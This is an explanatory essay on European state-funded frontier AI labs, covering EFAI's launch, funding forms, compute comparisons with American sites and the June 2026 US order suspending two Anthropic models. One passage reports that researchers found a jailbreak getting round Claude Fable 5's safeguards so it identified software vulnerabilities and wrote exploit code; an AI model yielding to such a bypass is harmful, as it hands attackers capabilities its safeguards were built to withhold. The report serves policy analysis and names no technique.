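# The case against state-funded frontier AI labs

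## What are governments funding, and who objects?

A state-funded frontier AI lab is an organisation, whether or not the state owns it, that relies on public money, computers or guarantees to train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Several governments, most of them European, are funding or planning such labs, and on 2 December 2026 seven of them launched a joint one in Paris, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Their stated aim is sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state or group of states can keep using without another state's permission, though writers differ on how much of the supply chain the term covers. The aim became more urgent in June 2026, when the US government barred everyone but US nationals from using two models from the American company Anthropic, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). Opponents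 argue that the money may be lost or may displace private investment, that Europe cannot reach the frontier, and that a model under government control concentrates too much power.

### Training a model and running it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. General-purpose means that one system can write software, draft a contract and answer a chemistry question. EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that buys and runs Europe's shared public supercomputers, describes such systems as able to adapt across domains. Because the highest available capability keeps rising, a lab must keep training new models to stay at the frontier, so a government that funds such a lab takes on a recurring expense.

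A large language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, consists of a very long list of numbers called parameters. In training, software hides the next token (a word or part of one) in a piece of text, and the model computes a probability for every token that might fill the gap. The software then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the correct token more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the software adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. When the model runs after training, its parameters stay fixed, and chips use them to compute a reply to each request, one token at a time.

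Both activities consume compute: specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and the time on them. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one chip used for one hour. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running takes about two. Suppose a lab trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 billion) × (20 trillion) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

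A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. The training run therefore needs a little over 8 million GPU-hours, or five weeks on 10,000 chips. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes only 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second on one chip. But a popular model might produce a billion such replies a day, which after 60 days would use more compute than the training run. AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, produce far more tokens per request than a chatbot.

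The example is small by current standards, and it leaves out the experiments and failed runs that come before a successful one. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, supports a European lab partly because costs are rising so fast. According to CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5 times a year, or about twelvefold in two years. The paper also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to afford frontier training.

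### How states pay

The lightest form of support is a research grant, where the state pays for work and takes no share in the result. Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is awarding such grants through a competition called Next Frontier AI. Under the rules in SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, up to ten teams start, each can receive up to 25 million euros in stages, and SPRIND drops some teams after every round. After two years at most three remain, and SPRIND then supports each of them in raising up to 1 billion euros for a lab. The public outlay is 125 million euros, and the founders give up no ownership, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*. SPRIND believes European researchers lack not only capital but also the engineering support, legal templates and company-building experience needed to turn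 a good hypothesis into a working lab.

In February 2026 the European Commission opened its own competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which will fund a single project to train a frontier model. National governments provide further funding. In June 2026 the French government announced 655 million euros for AI, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) called paltry compared with American spending.

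The next level of support is free use of public computers. The lab receives no cash, so this support is easy to overlook in a budget, but other researchers lose the hours the lab uses.

A government can also commit in advance to buy a lab's services or a data centre's capacity, and the owner can then borrow against that commitment. The EU plans to spend 10 billion euros on seven very large computing centres, called AI gigafactories, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that eighteen EU states have signed a joint procurement agreement for them.

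With a loan guarantee, a bank lends to the lab and the state promises to repay the bank if the lab cannot. Economists call this a contingent liability because it costs the public budget money only if the lab fails to repay. With an equity stake, the route an EU equity fund takes, the state buys shares, gains if the company prospers and loses its money if the company fails. The most involved option is full ownership, where the state covers the lab's costs and appoints its managers.

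This order is only a rough guide to risk. A large loan guarantee can expose taxpayers to a bigger loss than a small equity stake, and it may give the government no vote on what the lab does. Most real plans, including EFAI, also combine several forms.

### From a "CERN for AI" to EFAI

For years, European advocates' model was CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve countries established in 1954. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of Cairne, a confederation of European AI research laboratories, write that scientists have called for a "CERN for AI" for nearly ten years. They attribute CERN's success to its design. A treaty binds the member states to long-term funding. All the money is public, which keeps industry from steering decisions, and each country sends a scientist and a political delegate to the governing body. The work is concentrated in one place, and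 visiting researchers take what they learn back to their home institutions.

The idea entered EU politics in 2024, as a new Commission prepared to take office. CFG's *CERN for AI*, addressed to the incoming commissioners, asked for 35 billion euros over three years to secure competitive compute. Europe would use it to build its own frontier models, with trustworthy AI as the core mission. Staff would work at one central site, and the computers would be housed at one to five sites. The project would accept private co-funding after screening, which departs from the original CERN on a point that Hoos and Irgens consider essential.

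In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a summit in Paris that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". That month the European Commission (2025) proposed gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each and described them as "akin to a CERN for AI". It later added RAISE, a virtual research institute with 107 million euros. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* explains that the institute works as a distributed network. Hoos and Irgens accused the Commission of playing with words. Their complaint has factual support, since neither the computing centres nor the network of grants has a treaty or a common laboratory, as CERN has. But Hoos and Irgens want more public money for AI research, so their complaint is not an objection to state funding.

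EFAI grew out of a separate plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a non-profit lab with public and private backers. They called it the European Frontier AI Initiative, promised it would be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world, and planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026. Halfway through that quarter, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that funding, location and leadership were still undecided. The research priorities were clearer and included agents, "physical AI" for machines such as robots, and world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change.

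In The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter of 15 October, 59 European scientists, founders and other leaders asked governments for investment and flagship institutions. They warned that anything left out of the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which was then being negotiated, would not exist before 2035.

The launch came on 2 December, with "Future" replacing "Frontier" in the name. The main facts are in *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office. The seven founding states are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with support from the Commission. The founders put the first phase at more than 1 billion euros. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, and AMD, an American chip designer, have pledged 800 million euros over five years. The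 participating countries plan to contribute 100 million GPU-hours of public compute a year over the same length of time. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, roughly a ninth of the number planned for one gigafactory in 2025.

Private companies supply most of the cash announced so far, and governments supply the computing power. EFAI still counts as a state-funded lab because it could not do its work without that public computing power.

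EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body through which several EU states run a digital project together. One existing example is the Digital Commons EDIC, which supports open-source software. It won Commission approval in October 2025 with five founding states, whose assembly unanimously chose its director, according to NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026). All seven EFAI states are founders or observers of that consortium. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that EFAI should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Its advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

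The founders describe a lab for research that is too slow to pay off for venture capital and needs too much compute and engineering for universities. It will be a non-profit that practises open science and looks "beyond large language models" for the next generation of methods. Its results are meant to lead to new companies. Open science normally means publishing methods and findings, but it does not by itself commit a lab to releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

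Many of the published objections are to a "European OpenAI", a public champion that would train a large language model to match the American ones and compete with them for customers. CFG's 35-billion-euro plan and the Commission's Grand Challenge are much closer to that description than EFAI is. The argument that Europe has already lost the race in chatbots has little bearing on a lab that intends to work on something else, but doubts about political interference or wasted money apply to any lab that depends on public support. A non-profit with distant goals may also be harder to judge than a company with sales.

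Politicians have blurred the distinction themselves. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said at the end of the summit, "We can win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). At the same event, eight companies, including Airbus, BMW and the French AI developer Mistral, pledged to speed up AI development in Europe (Euronews, *Eight European groups join forces at Paris tech creators summit*, 2026). That pledge is separate from EFAI.

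### The critics

Four groups oppose state-funded frontier labs, and they often disagree with one another.

Market liberals are economists, commentators and think tanks who distrust industrial policy, which steers public money towards chosen industries or firms. Their objection is not specific to AI, and many of them would raise it against a subsidised car maker or chip factory.

A second group, which includes economists and business leaders, wants Europe to adopt foreign AI quickly instead of competing to build its own, an approach called a second-mover strategy. Many of them don't object to public spending in itself. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that von der Leyen and the chief executive of Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI tools to lawyers, have taken a similar line, while the heads of Mistral and the German translation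 company DeepL have argued against it. The camps are not clearly separated, since von der Leyen's own Commission backs EFAI.

Public-interest campaigners work on digital rights, corporate power, labour or the environment. Many of them, like the supporters of state funding, dislike depending on American technology companies. They may oppose the same subsidy as the market liberals but want the state to play a larger role.

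The last group consists of researchers and advocates who fear that advanced AI could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. Most of them are at least as worried about private labs as about public ones. The same fear leads some people to support state-funded labs. CFG, for example, wants a European lab partly because nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI safe and reliable.

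## Why do supporters want a frontier model of their own?

Supporters of a European frontier model worry most about losing access to American ones. These models typically run on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can cut off European users at any time, and the US government can order it to. Until June 2026 that danger was mostly hypothetical.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of what followed. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing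 how to exploit one. The US government acted after learning of their report.

In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered the company's own foreign employees. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips.

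Anthropic obeyed but argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product offered to hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. The company later reported that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

G7 leaders met at Évian in France the following week. Delegates talked mainly with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about an exemption for "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The EU wanted Mythos in particular, to study what it might do to banks' computer systems. Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries had used Mythos to scan their own systems, according to The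 Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026), but no European bank had it.

Macron called the order "strictly nationalist". Newsday (2026) reported that he also warned that American AI firms would lose value if they could switch off access at will, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. Von der Leyen appealed to shared interest. In remarks carried by The National (2026), she said Europe and America both gain if Europeans can safely use the best models, because they use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected.

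Access came back in stages. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, while Fable 5 stayed off (Constantin, 27 June 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped its controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic announced that day that Mythos 5 was back too, although a day earlier the company was still working with the government on access for partners abroad.

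Anthropic had by then added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms during ordinary programming. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models that matter for national security, along with staff and compute for joint research.

### From dependence to a home-grown model

A week after the order, an investor argued for a European model in Air Street Press' *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*. The essay predicts that hospitals will use AI to sort scans, banks to catch fraud and defence ministries to plan for conflict. It argues that as AI takes over programming, research and design, it becomes an input to every other industry, so a country without a frontier model loses control over much more than one sector.

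Supporters then argue that a foreign government can stop the supply, as Washington had just done. Users could turn to open-weight models, but Air Street Press considers these either Chinese, which replaces one dependence with a more difficult one, or too far behind. Supporters also think time is short, because AI systems are starting to help improve themselves, which makes a leader harder to catch every month. In November the EU's envoy for industrial AI gave Europe a year to eighteen months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

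The essay concedes in its conclusion that Europe cannot match American spending and that pretending otherwise wastes money. It describes the aim as "not parity, it is leverage". In its view, a country needs a credible model on its own soil, good enough to get by on if it loses access to foreign ones. Having that alternative would help it bargain for access to better models.

This treats a home-grown model as a kind of insurance, and a little arithmetic makes the terms of the dispute clearer. Let *p* be the chance of a cut-off in a given year, *L* the damage it would do to a country with no model of its own, and *M* the smaller damage to a country that has one. The model is then worth

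*p* × (*L* − *M*)

a year, plus whatever it adds in negotiations. Suppose the chance is 5%, the damage 100 billion euros, and a home-grown model would halve it. The insurance is worth 2.5 billion euros a year. Nobody knows the true values, but a critic can dispute the likelihood of a cut-off, the damage or the usefulness of the substitute without denying that Europe is dependent.

The substitute would also depend on American technology. EFAI's partners include the American company AMD, and Washington can restrict chips as well as models. A trained model would keep running on chips already installed in Europe, so a chip ban would cause disruption more slowly than the June order did, but it would still delay the training of the next model.

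The argument also does not show that the state should pay. Air Street Press asks governments to be demanding early customers, companies to build their own models, and universities to stop trying to extract value from spin-out companies. None of that requires a public lab. Supporters of public funding need a further premise. The usual one from economics is that this kind of insurance protects the whole country, but a private lab cannot charge everyone who benefits, so investors will put up too little money.

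### The open letter

The 59 signatories of the open letter on the EU budget, 30 entrepreneurs and 29 scientists, ask for public money. They released the letter on 18 November, a month after the date it carries, according to *'Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution', 59 tech leaders warn* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories include the chief executives of DeepL and the voice-software company ElevenLabs, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the Nobel laureate in economics Philippe Aghion, according to *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026). Kostanic also cites Epoch AI's figures that the EU had about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity between 2022 and mid-2026, and the United States about 72%.

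Besides a cut-off, the signatories fear that Europe will lose its competitiveness and its ability to shape the future on its own terms. In The54's letter, they ask for a dedicated AI allocation in the next EU budget, "at a scale visible from Washington and Beijing", which would draw in several times as much private money. They also want elite AI institutes funded jointly by the EU and its member states and governed by scientists. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) points out that they name no sum.

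Much of the rest would appeal to the market liberals who oppose state-funded labs. The signatories want binding cuts to regulation, a single set of company rules across the EU, and pension and insurance savings steered into funds for growing companies. They want leaders to review published targets for investment, compute, talent and adoption every year. The institutes they describe would be modelled on the ELLIS Institutes, existing European centres for AI research, so they would resemble EFAI more than a European OpenAI. The signatories also want current EU technology budgets to go to European AI providers, and several of them run such companies.

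One can accept the danger without supporting a European model. In *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues (2026) call guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial. Presenting the strategy in September, the group warned that the EU could become irrevocably dependent on a handful of foreign governments and individuals (trend.at, *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb*, 2026). Yet the strategy concentrates on securing access to foreign models, because a successful European one would cost so much. Aghion contributed to the strategy and also signed the letter, though contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the strategy.

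### The reply from Garicano and Grimm

In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, written within days of the order, Pieter Garicano and Simon Grimm dispute that AI creates a new kind of dependence. Europeans have relied on American software for two decades. Google earned a great deal of money from them, and in exchange they got Maps, Gmail and Search. Garicano and Grimm write that AI may matter much more to the economy, but the relationship is of the same kind.

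They also argue that countries catch up by importing technology. Mexico, Argentina and Brazil spent much of the twentieth century trying to replace imports with domestic products and fell behind, while Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich by joining global manufacturing. A country that depends on others for one technology can still lead in another. If AI speeds up plasma physics, for example, Germany could build the fusion reactors.

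The history is mixed. South Korea and Taiwan imported technology eagerly, but their governments also protected and financed chosen industries while those industries learned. An imported machine keeps working if the exporting country later blocks exports, whereas a model that runs on the seller's computers stops at once. Gmail could be cut off in the same way, which supports Garicano and Grimm's comparison. But governments do not usually regard an email service as a possible weapon, and they increasingly see frontier models that way.

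Their most direct answer to the insurance argument is that Europe can make a cut-off less likely by using American AI more. The more European customers an American company has, the more it loses from a ban and the harder it will lobby against one. They cite Nvidia, which lobbies Washington for permission to sell chips in China because the market is so large. The example shows that a large market can lead a company to lobby against restrictions, but the size of the Chinese market did not stop Washington from imposing them.

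Garicano and Grimm also doubt that a joint European effort would bring much leverage. In a stand-off with Washington, Eastern European countries that need American troops to deter Russia might yield to pressure, and involving them could weaken everyone else's position. This concern applies to EFAI, whose seven founders include Finland and Poland, which both border Russia.

### How well June fits either case

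Supporters are right that a foreign government can stop the supply of a frontier model within hours, without warning or much explanation, and that allies are not automatically exempt. Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE said in Newsday's report that such a cut-off could leave Europe or Canada extremely vulnerable. He also described the European mood as "a desire to do something about it, whatever that is". This suggests that the policies that follow may be poorly thought out.

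The interruption was much milder than the one Air Street Press imagines, in which a single order disrupts every institution that depends on a model. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so hardly any hospital or bank could have come to depend on it. Customers could switch to other American models, either Anthropic's older ones or OpenAI's. They would have needed a European one only if Washington had blocked all the American models at once. The June order makes such a block easier to imagine, but it is weak evidence that one will happen.

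It is unclear whether Washington was targeting foreigners. Garicano and Grimm read the early reporting to mean that the administration wanted the model turned off for everyone and that export controls were the quickest legal way to do it. A jailbreak that any user could exploit fits that reading. But Siddiqui (2026), in *Anthropic's most advanced AI models could be restored shortly*, described reports that the administration was concerned about ties between China and SK Telecom, a South Korean partner with access to Mythos. American organisations also got Mythos 5 back first, which counts against Garicano and Grimm's reading, though Americans and foreigners waited equally long for Fable 5.

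The US government lifted the controls after Anthropic made commitments to it, an outcome that neither side's theory of leverage explains. Macron's warning about lost value and the talks on trusted partners may have helped, but there is no direct evidence that they did, or that fear of losing European customers influenced the decision. A European model would have given users an alternative, but it would not have resolved the US government's security concern about an American product.

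A longer wait for each new model may be a more realistic danger than a total cut-off. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, but that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so the June order may not have been a one-off. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) warns that if such blocks become frequent, British companies that build on American models will work a step behind their American competitors. A British model would close that gap only if it were better than the older American models still on sale, whereas in a total cut-off it would not have to compete with them.

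## Could a publicly funded European lab reach the frontier?

The closer a European model came to the best American ones, the more useful it would be in a dispute with Washington. On current plans EFAI cannot close the gap through scale, because it would have only one or two per cent of the computing power of the largest American site. Critics also said in June 2026 that Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were still behind the leading labs despite spending far more than any European programme. That comparison is now weaker, because both companies have since caught up with some of those labs and a Chinese lab has come close with less.

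### Compute

EFAI's 100 million GPU-hours a year would keep about 11,400 chips running nonstop. That is generous by the standards of European public research. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a publicly funded project that builds open language models, announced a grant of over 10 million GPU-hours on four of the EU's shared supercomputers. EFAI would get about ten times as much every year. At the chip speed assumed earlier, it could train the 100-billion-parameter example model about twelve times a year, or use the whole year's allowance on one run of 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, with nothing left for experiments.

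xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, has two neighbouring sites in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Epoch AI, which works from satellite images and permits, estimates that Colossus 2 alone has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick. If EFAI's chips were H100s, Colossus 2 would be about 130 times as powerful, and it could get through EFAI's yearly allowance in under three days:

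100,000,000 ÷ 1,475,000 ≈ 68 hours

The ratio depends on which chips EFAI gets, because some do more work per GPU-hour than others. One of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips does about 2.5 times as much as an H100, which would cut the ratio to about 50. Some of Europe's public supercomputers have older chips that do about a third as much, which would raise it to about 400. Simply counting chips gives a ratio of 60 to 70, near the lower end of that range. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 670,000 chips for the whole Memphis campus, and Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* gives roughly 770,000, compared with EFAI's 11,400.

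In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, an earlier case for a European lab, Reddel and Pataki of CFG estimated that the project would probably need 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each superchip contains two GPUs, for a total of 400,000, which is 35 times EFAI's number and equals about a million H100s in computing power. The forecast was good, since OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the second largest in Epoch AI's late-November estimates, has the computing power of 1.019 million H100s.

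The largest sites are also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Meta's planned Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. SpaceX now expects to have about 13 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, ten times what the Memphis campus uses. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) think that is possible and identify sites for more than 9 gigawatts. EFAI's allowance is due to stay at 100 million hours a year for five years, so its computing power would grow only if those hours moved to faster chips.

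The location of the chips also matters because they constantly exchange their adjustments to the parameters during training. Four groups of 3,000 chips in four countries are therefore less useful than 12,000 in one building. OpenEuroLLM's computing hours are on machines in Finland, Italy, Germany and Spain. The Finnish machine uses AMD chips and the others use Nvidia's, so engineers also have to adapt their software. Reddel and Pataki wanted at most five campuses with very fast links between them.

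The comparison with Colossus makes EFAI look weaker than it is, because xAI does not use all of that computing power for its own models. Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 1* records that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to lease the whole of Colossus 1, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor among the users of Colossus 2. The leading companies also use much of their compute to answer customers' requests, which a research lab would hardly need to do. But even a tenth of Colossus 2 would be about 13 times as powerful as EFAI's allowance, if EFAI's chips were H100s.

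The leases also show that a lab can reach the frontier on other companies' computers. Anthropic trains and runs its models largely in data centres that belong to Amazon and others. A European lab with enough money could do the same, so its shortage of compute is mostly due to a lack of funding. But most of the large sites for rent are American, and a lab that rented them would again depend on the US government's goodwill.

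### Researchers' pay

Garicano and Grimm report that Meta has offered salaries of over 100 million dollars to attract the best researchers. EFAI's private partners have pledged 160 million euros a year. If each researcher cost 400,000 euros a year, which is high for a public institute, 200 of them would use up half of that money, and a single offer on Meta's scale would use up more.

Companies usually pay such sums largely in shares, which a non-profit does not have. EFAI wants its research to lead to new companies, and researchers could own part of those. That might help EFAI recruit, but it would also give its best researchers a reason to leave once their work succeeded.

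Reddel and Pataki, who support a public lab, admit that private companies could easily outbid it for talent. They cite a finding that 55% of top AI researchers work in the United States and Britain. Their remedy is to hire well-known scientists whom others want to work with, as the British and American governments did when they recruited Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano to their AI safety institutes. Those institutes were set up mainly to test other organisations' models, which takes far fewer people than training a frontier model. Still, these hires are evidence that some leading researchers will take a government job for reasons other than pay. EFAI can offer open publication and several years of work without a product deadline, both now rarer at the large companies.

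### Electricity and planning permission

In the two months before the June order, Garicano and Grimm interviewed several European data-centre operators. All said nobody would build at scale in Europe without subsidies. Part of the reason is that electricity is expensive and the population is dense. In Scandinavia and Iberia, where these problems are milder, companies are building smaller centres on commercial terms.

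A rough calculation suggests that electricity prices alone would not stop a frontier lab. Heffernan gives Epoch AI's estimates that the Colossus campus cost 48.7 billion dollars and that its computers draw 1.29 gigawatts. Suppose the same campus stood in Europe and paid 5 cents more for each kilowatt-hour. Running at full power for a year, it would pay an extra

1.29 million kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.05 ≈ $565 million

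If the equipment lasts five years, it costs nearly 10 billion dollars a year, and the more expensive electricity adds about 6% to that, or somewhat more with cooling. A government that wants a model on its own soil could decide to pay the extra, though a company that competes on price to sell computing time might well go to Texas to save that much.

Permission to build is harder to secure with money. xAI filled a disused appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 chips in 122 days and generated some of the power on site with gas turbines, according to Data Centre Magazine. Sherwood News' *Clash of the titans* reports that 35 portable turbines ran without permits through a loophole, over the objections of watchdog groups. Part of xAI's speed therefore came from avoiding a check meant to protect nearby residents, and many Europeans would not want their governments to do the same. Garicano and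 Grimm's example of slow planning is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Dutch planning laws are holding up its expansion.

Power and planning problems won't affect EFAI much at first, because its 11,400 chips would draw around 20 megawatts and it will use public computing centres instead of building its own. These problems matter more for the gigafactories, and EFAI would face them if it tried to grow to the size of the leading labs.

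Garicano and Grimm write that American companies keep their biggest data centres out of Europe partly because they fear new copyright rules, fines and taxes after they invest. A publicly funded lab would have less to fear from such measures, but it would have fewer large private data centres nearby to rent.

### Divided governments and slow procurement

Seven states have to agree on what EFAI does, and each will want something for its contribution. Even CFG, which supports the lab, urged its founders to move away from decisions by consensus. Reddel and Pataki warned that such a project depends on leaders whose countries are going through political or economic upheaval. A new government in one founding state could reconsider its share of the computing hours long before the five years end.

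Vienna, Prague and the Spanish town of Móra la Nova have already bid for sites in the gigafactory programme, according to The Good Lobby, a campaign group. Spreading the chips over more countries would satisfy more governments but make it harder to train one large model.

Garicano and Grimm point out that national governments, not the Commission, control labour markets, taxes, permits and energy. A joint lab would therefore have little power over the conditions that hold it back. They think each government could do more for its own country by changing those conditions. Germany, for example, could restart its nuclear power stations.

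The gigafactories also show how slowly public purchasing moves. The Commission presented the plan in February 2025, and an informal call drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The formal call opened on 30 July 2026, almost a year and a half later. The 10 billion euros of public money should attract at least 20 billion from private investors (Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*). But Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about 1 billion of the 30 billion was committed when the call opened. According to The Good Lobby's timeline, bidding closes on 12 November, decisions follow in early 2027 and the first sites open in 2027 at the earliest.

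The delay is damaging because the leaders grow so quickly. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips as fast as those in a GB200 would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. In February 2025 that would have made it the largest AI site in the world, ahead of Colossus 1 with 200,000. By the time bidding closed in November 2026, Colossus 2 was almost six times as powerful as this gigafactory would be, and nobody had yet won a contract to build one.

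Governments have good reasons to buy slowly. Open tenders make it harder to favour a friend or overpay, and a state that skipped them to save a year could lose more than it gained. EFAI avoids some of this delay by using computers that governments already own or have ordered. But it has also been delayed, from a launch in early 2026 to a start in the second quarter of 2027, and it still needs approval as an EDIC. According to the Élysée, the Commission has promised to speed up that approval.

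### Meta and xAI

Garicano and Grimm ask supporters of a European model why it would do better than Meta. In June they wrote that Meta would spend 125 billion dollars on chips in 2026, more than the 114 billion that Germany spends on defence, and was still failing to catch up. They added that Musk had also "tried and failed to build a good AI model". A committee of governments with a fraction of the budget seems unlikely to succeed where companies with that much money and freedom have failed.

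In October Meta raised the lower end of its planned capital spending for 2026 to 135 billion dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts’ Average* (2026). That is about four times the whole gigafactory programme, including private money not yet raised. Meta's capital spending had nearly doubled in a year, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Meta (2026) reported a 37% fall in quarterly operating income despite rising revenue, partly because of AI spending and partly because of legal settlements.

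These sums are higher than the cost of reaching the frontier. Capital spending includes buildings and power equipment as well as chips. Meta also needs computers to run its social networks and advertising, and to serve AI models to a very large number of users. No published figure shows how much it spends on developing frontier models.

The other half of the comparison, that Meta and xAI had failed, was out of date by September. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several tests into a single index, on which Meta's first Muse Spark model scored 43 in April. By early August the third scored 54, which put Meta level with SpaceXAI and third among American labs (Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026)). The next version, on 2 September, scored 61 and tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 (Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026)). A more powerful variant,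 open only to partners, trailed just two Claude models. About three of the seven points gained since August came from a change in the scoring, but the improvement since April is still large.

The leaders then moved ahead again. In November Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's model first on the index, OpenAI's second and Google's new Gemini 4 Neon third. That left Meta and SpaceXAI outside the top three, though a ranking does not measure how far behind they were.

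xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, if only for a while. This counts against Garicano and Grimm's more pessimistic suggestion, in the same essay, that the leaders may use their best models and the revenue from them to improve faster than everyone else, until nobody can catch up. In June they saw Google falling further behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have all gained ground at some point since then. The essay allows that the leaders may not pull away, noting that Google sells millions of chips to Anthropic instead of keeping them for its own lab, which would be an odd choice if Google expected the winner to take everything.

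Supporters of a European lab can take only limited comfort from Meta's recovery. It shows that a late entrant with enormous resources can catch up, but EFAI does not have those resources. A more useful case for Europe would be a lab that came close to the frontier cheaply.

### Catching up with less

The best example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In August it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Meta and SpaceXAI both scored 54 and the leader, Claude Opus 5, scored 61. Chinese labs work under American restrictions on advanced chips. Epoch AI's list of large data centres includes only one Chinese site, owned by Alibaba. In January that site had the computing power of 130,000 H100s, about a sixth of what Meta's Prometheus site had by May. Moonshot may use other computers, some of them outside China, so these figures do not establish what Kimi K3 cost. But they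 make it hard to argue that only a company with Meta's budget can get close to the frontier.

Sceptics doubt that the Chinese models are as good as their scores suggest. One commenter at Silicon Continent, the newsletter that published Garicano and Grimm's essay, writes that Chinese developers have reported inflated results and that independent tests show their models falling further behind. The commenter cites an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that the US government published in May. Misreporting by developers would not explain Kimi K3's score, because Artificial Analysis runs its own tests. But a developer can still train a model to do well on the kinds of question in such tests, and users may then find it less capable than its score suggests.

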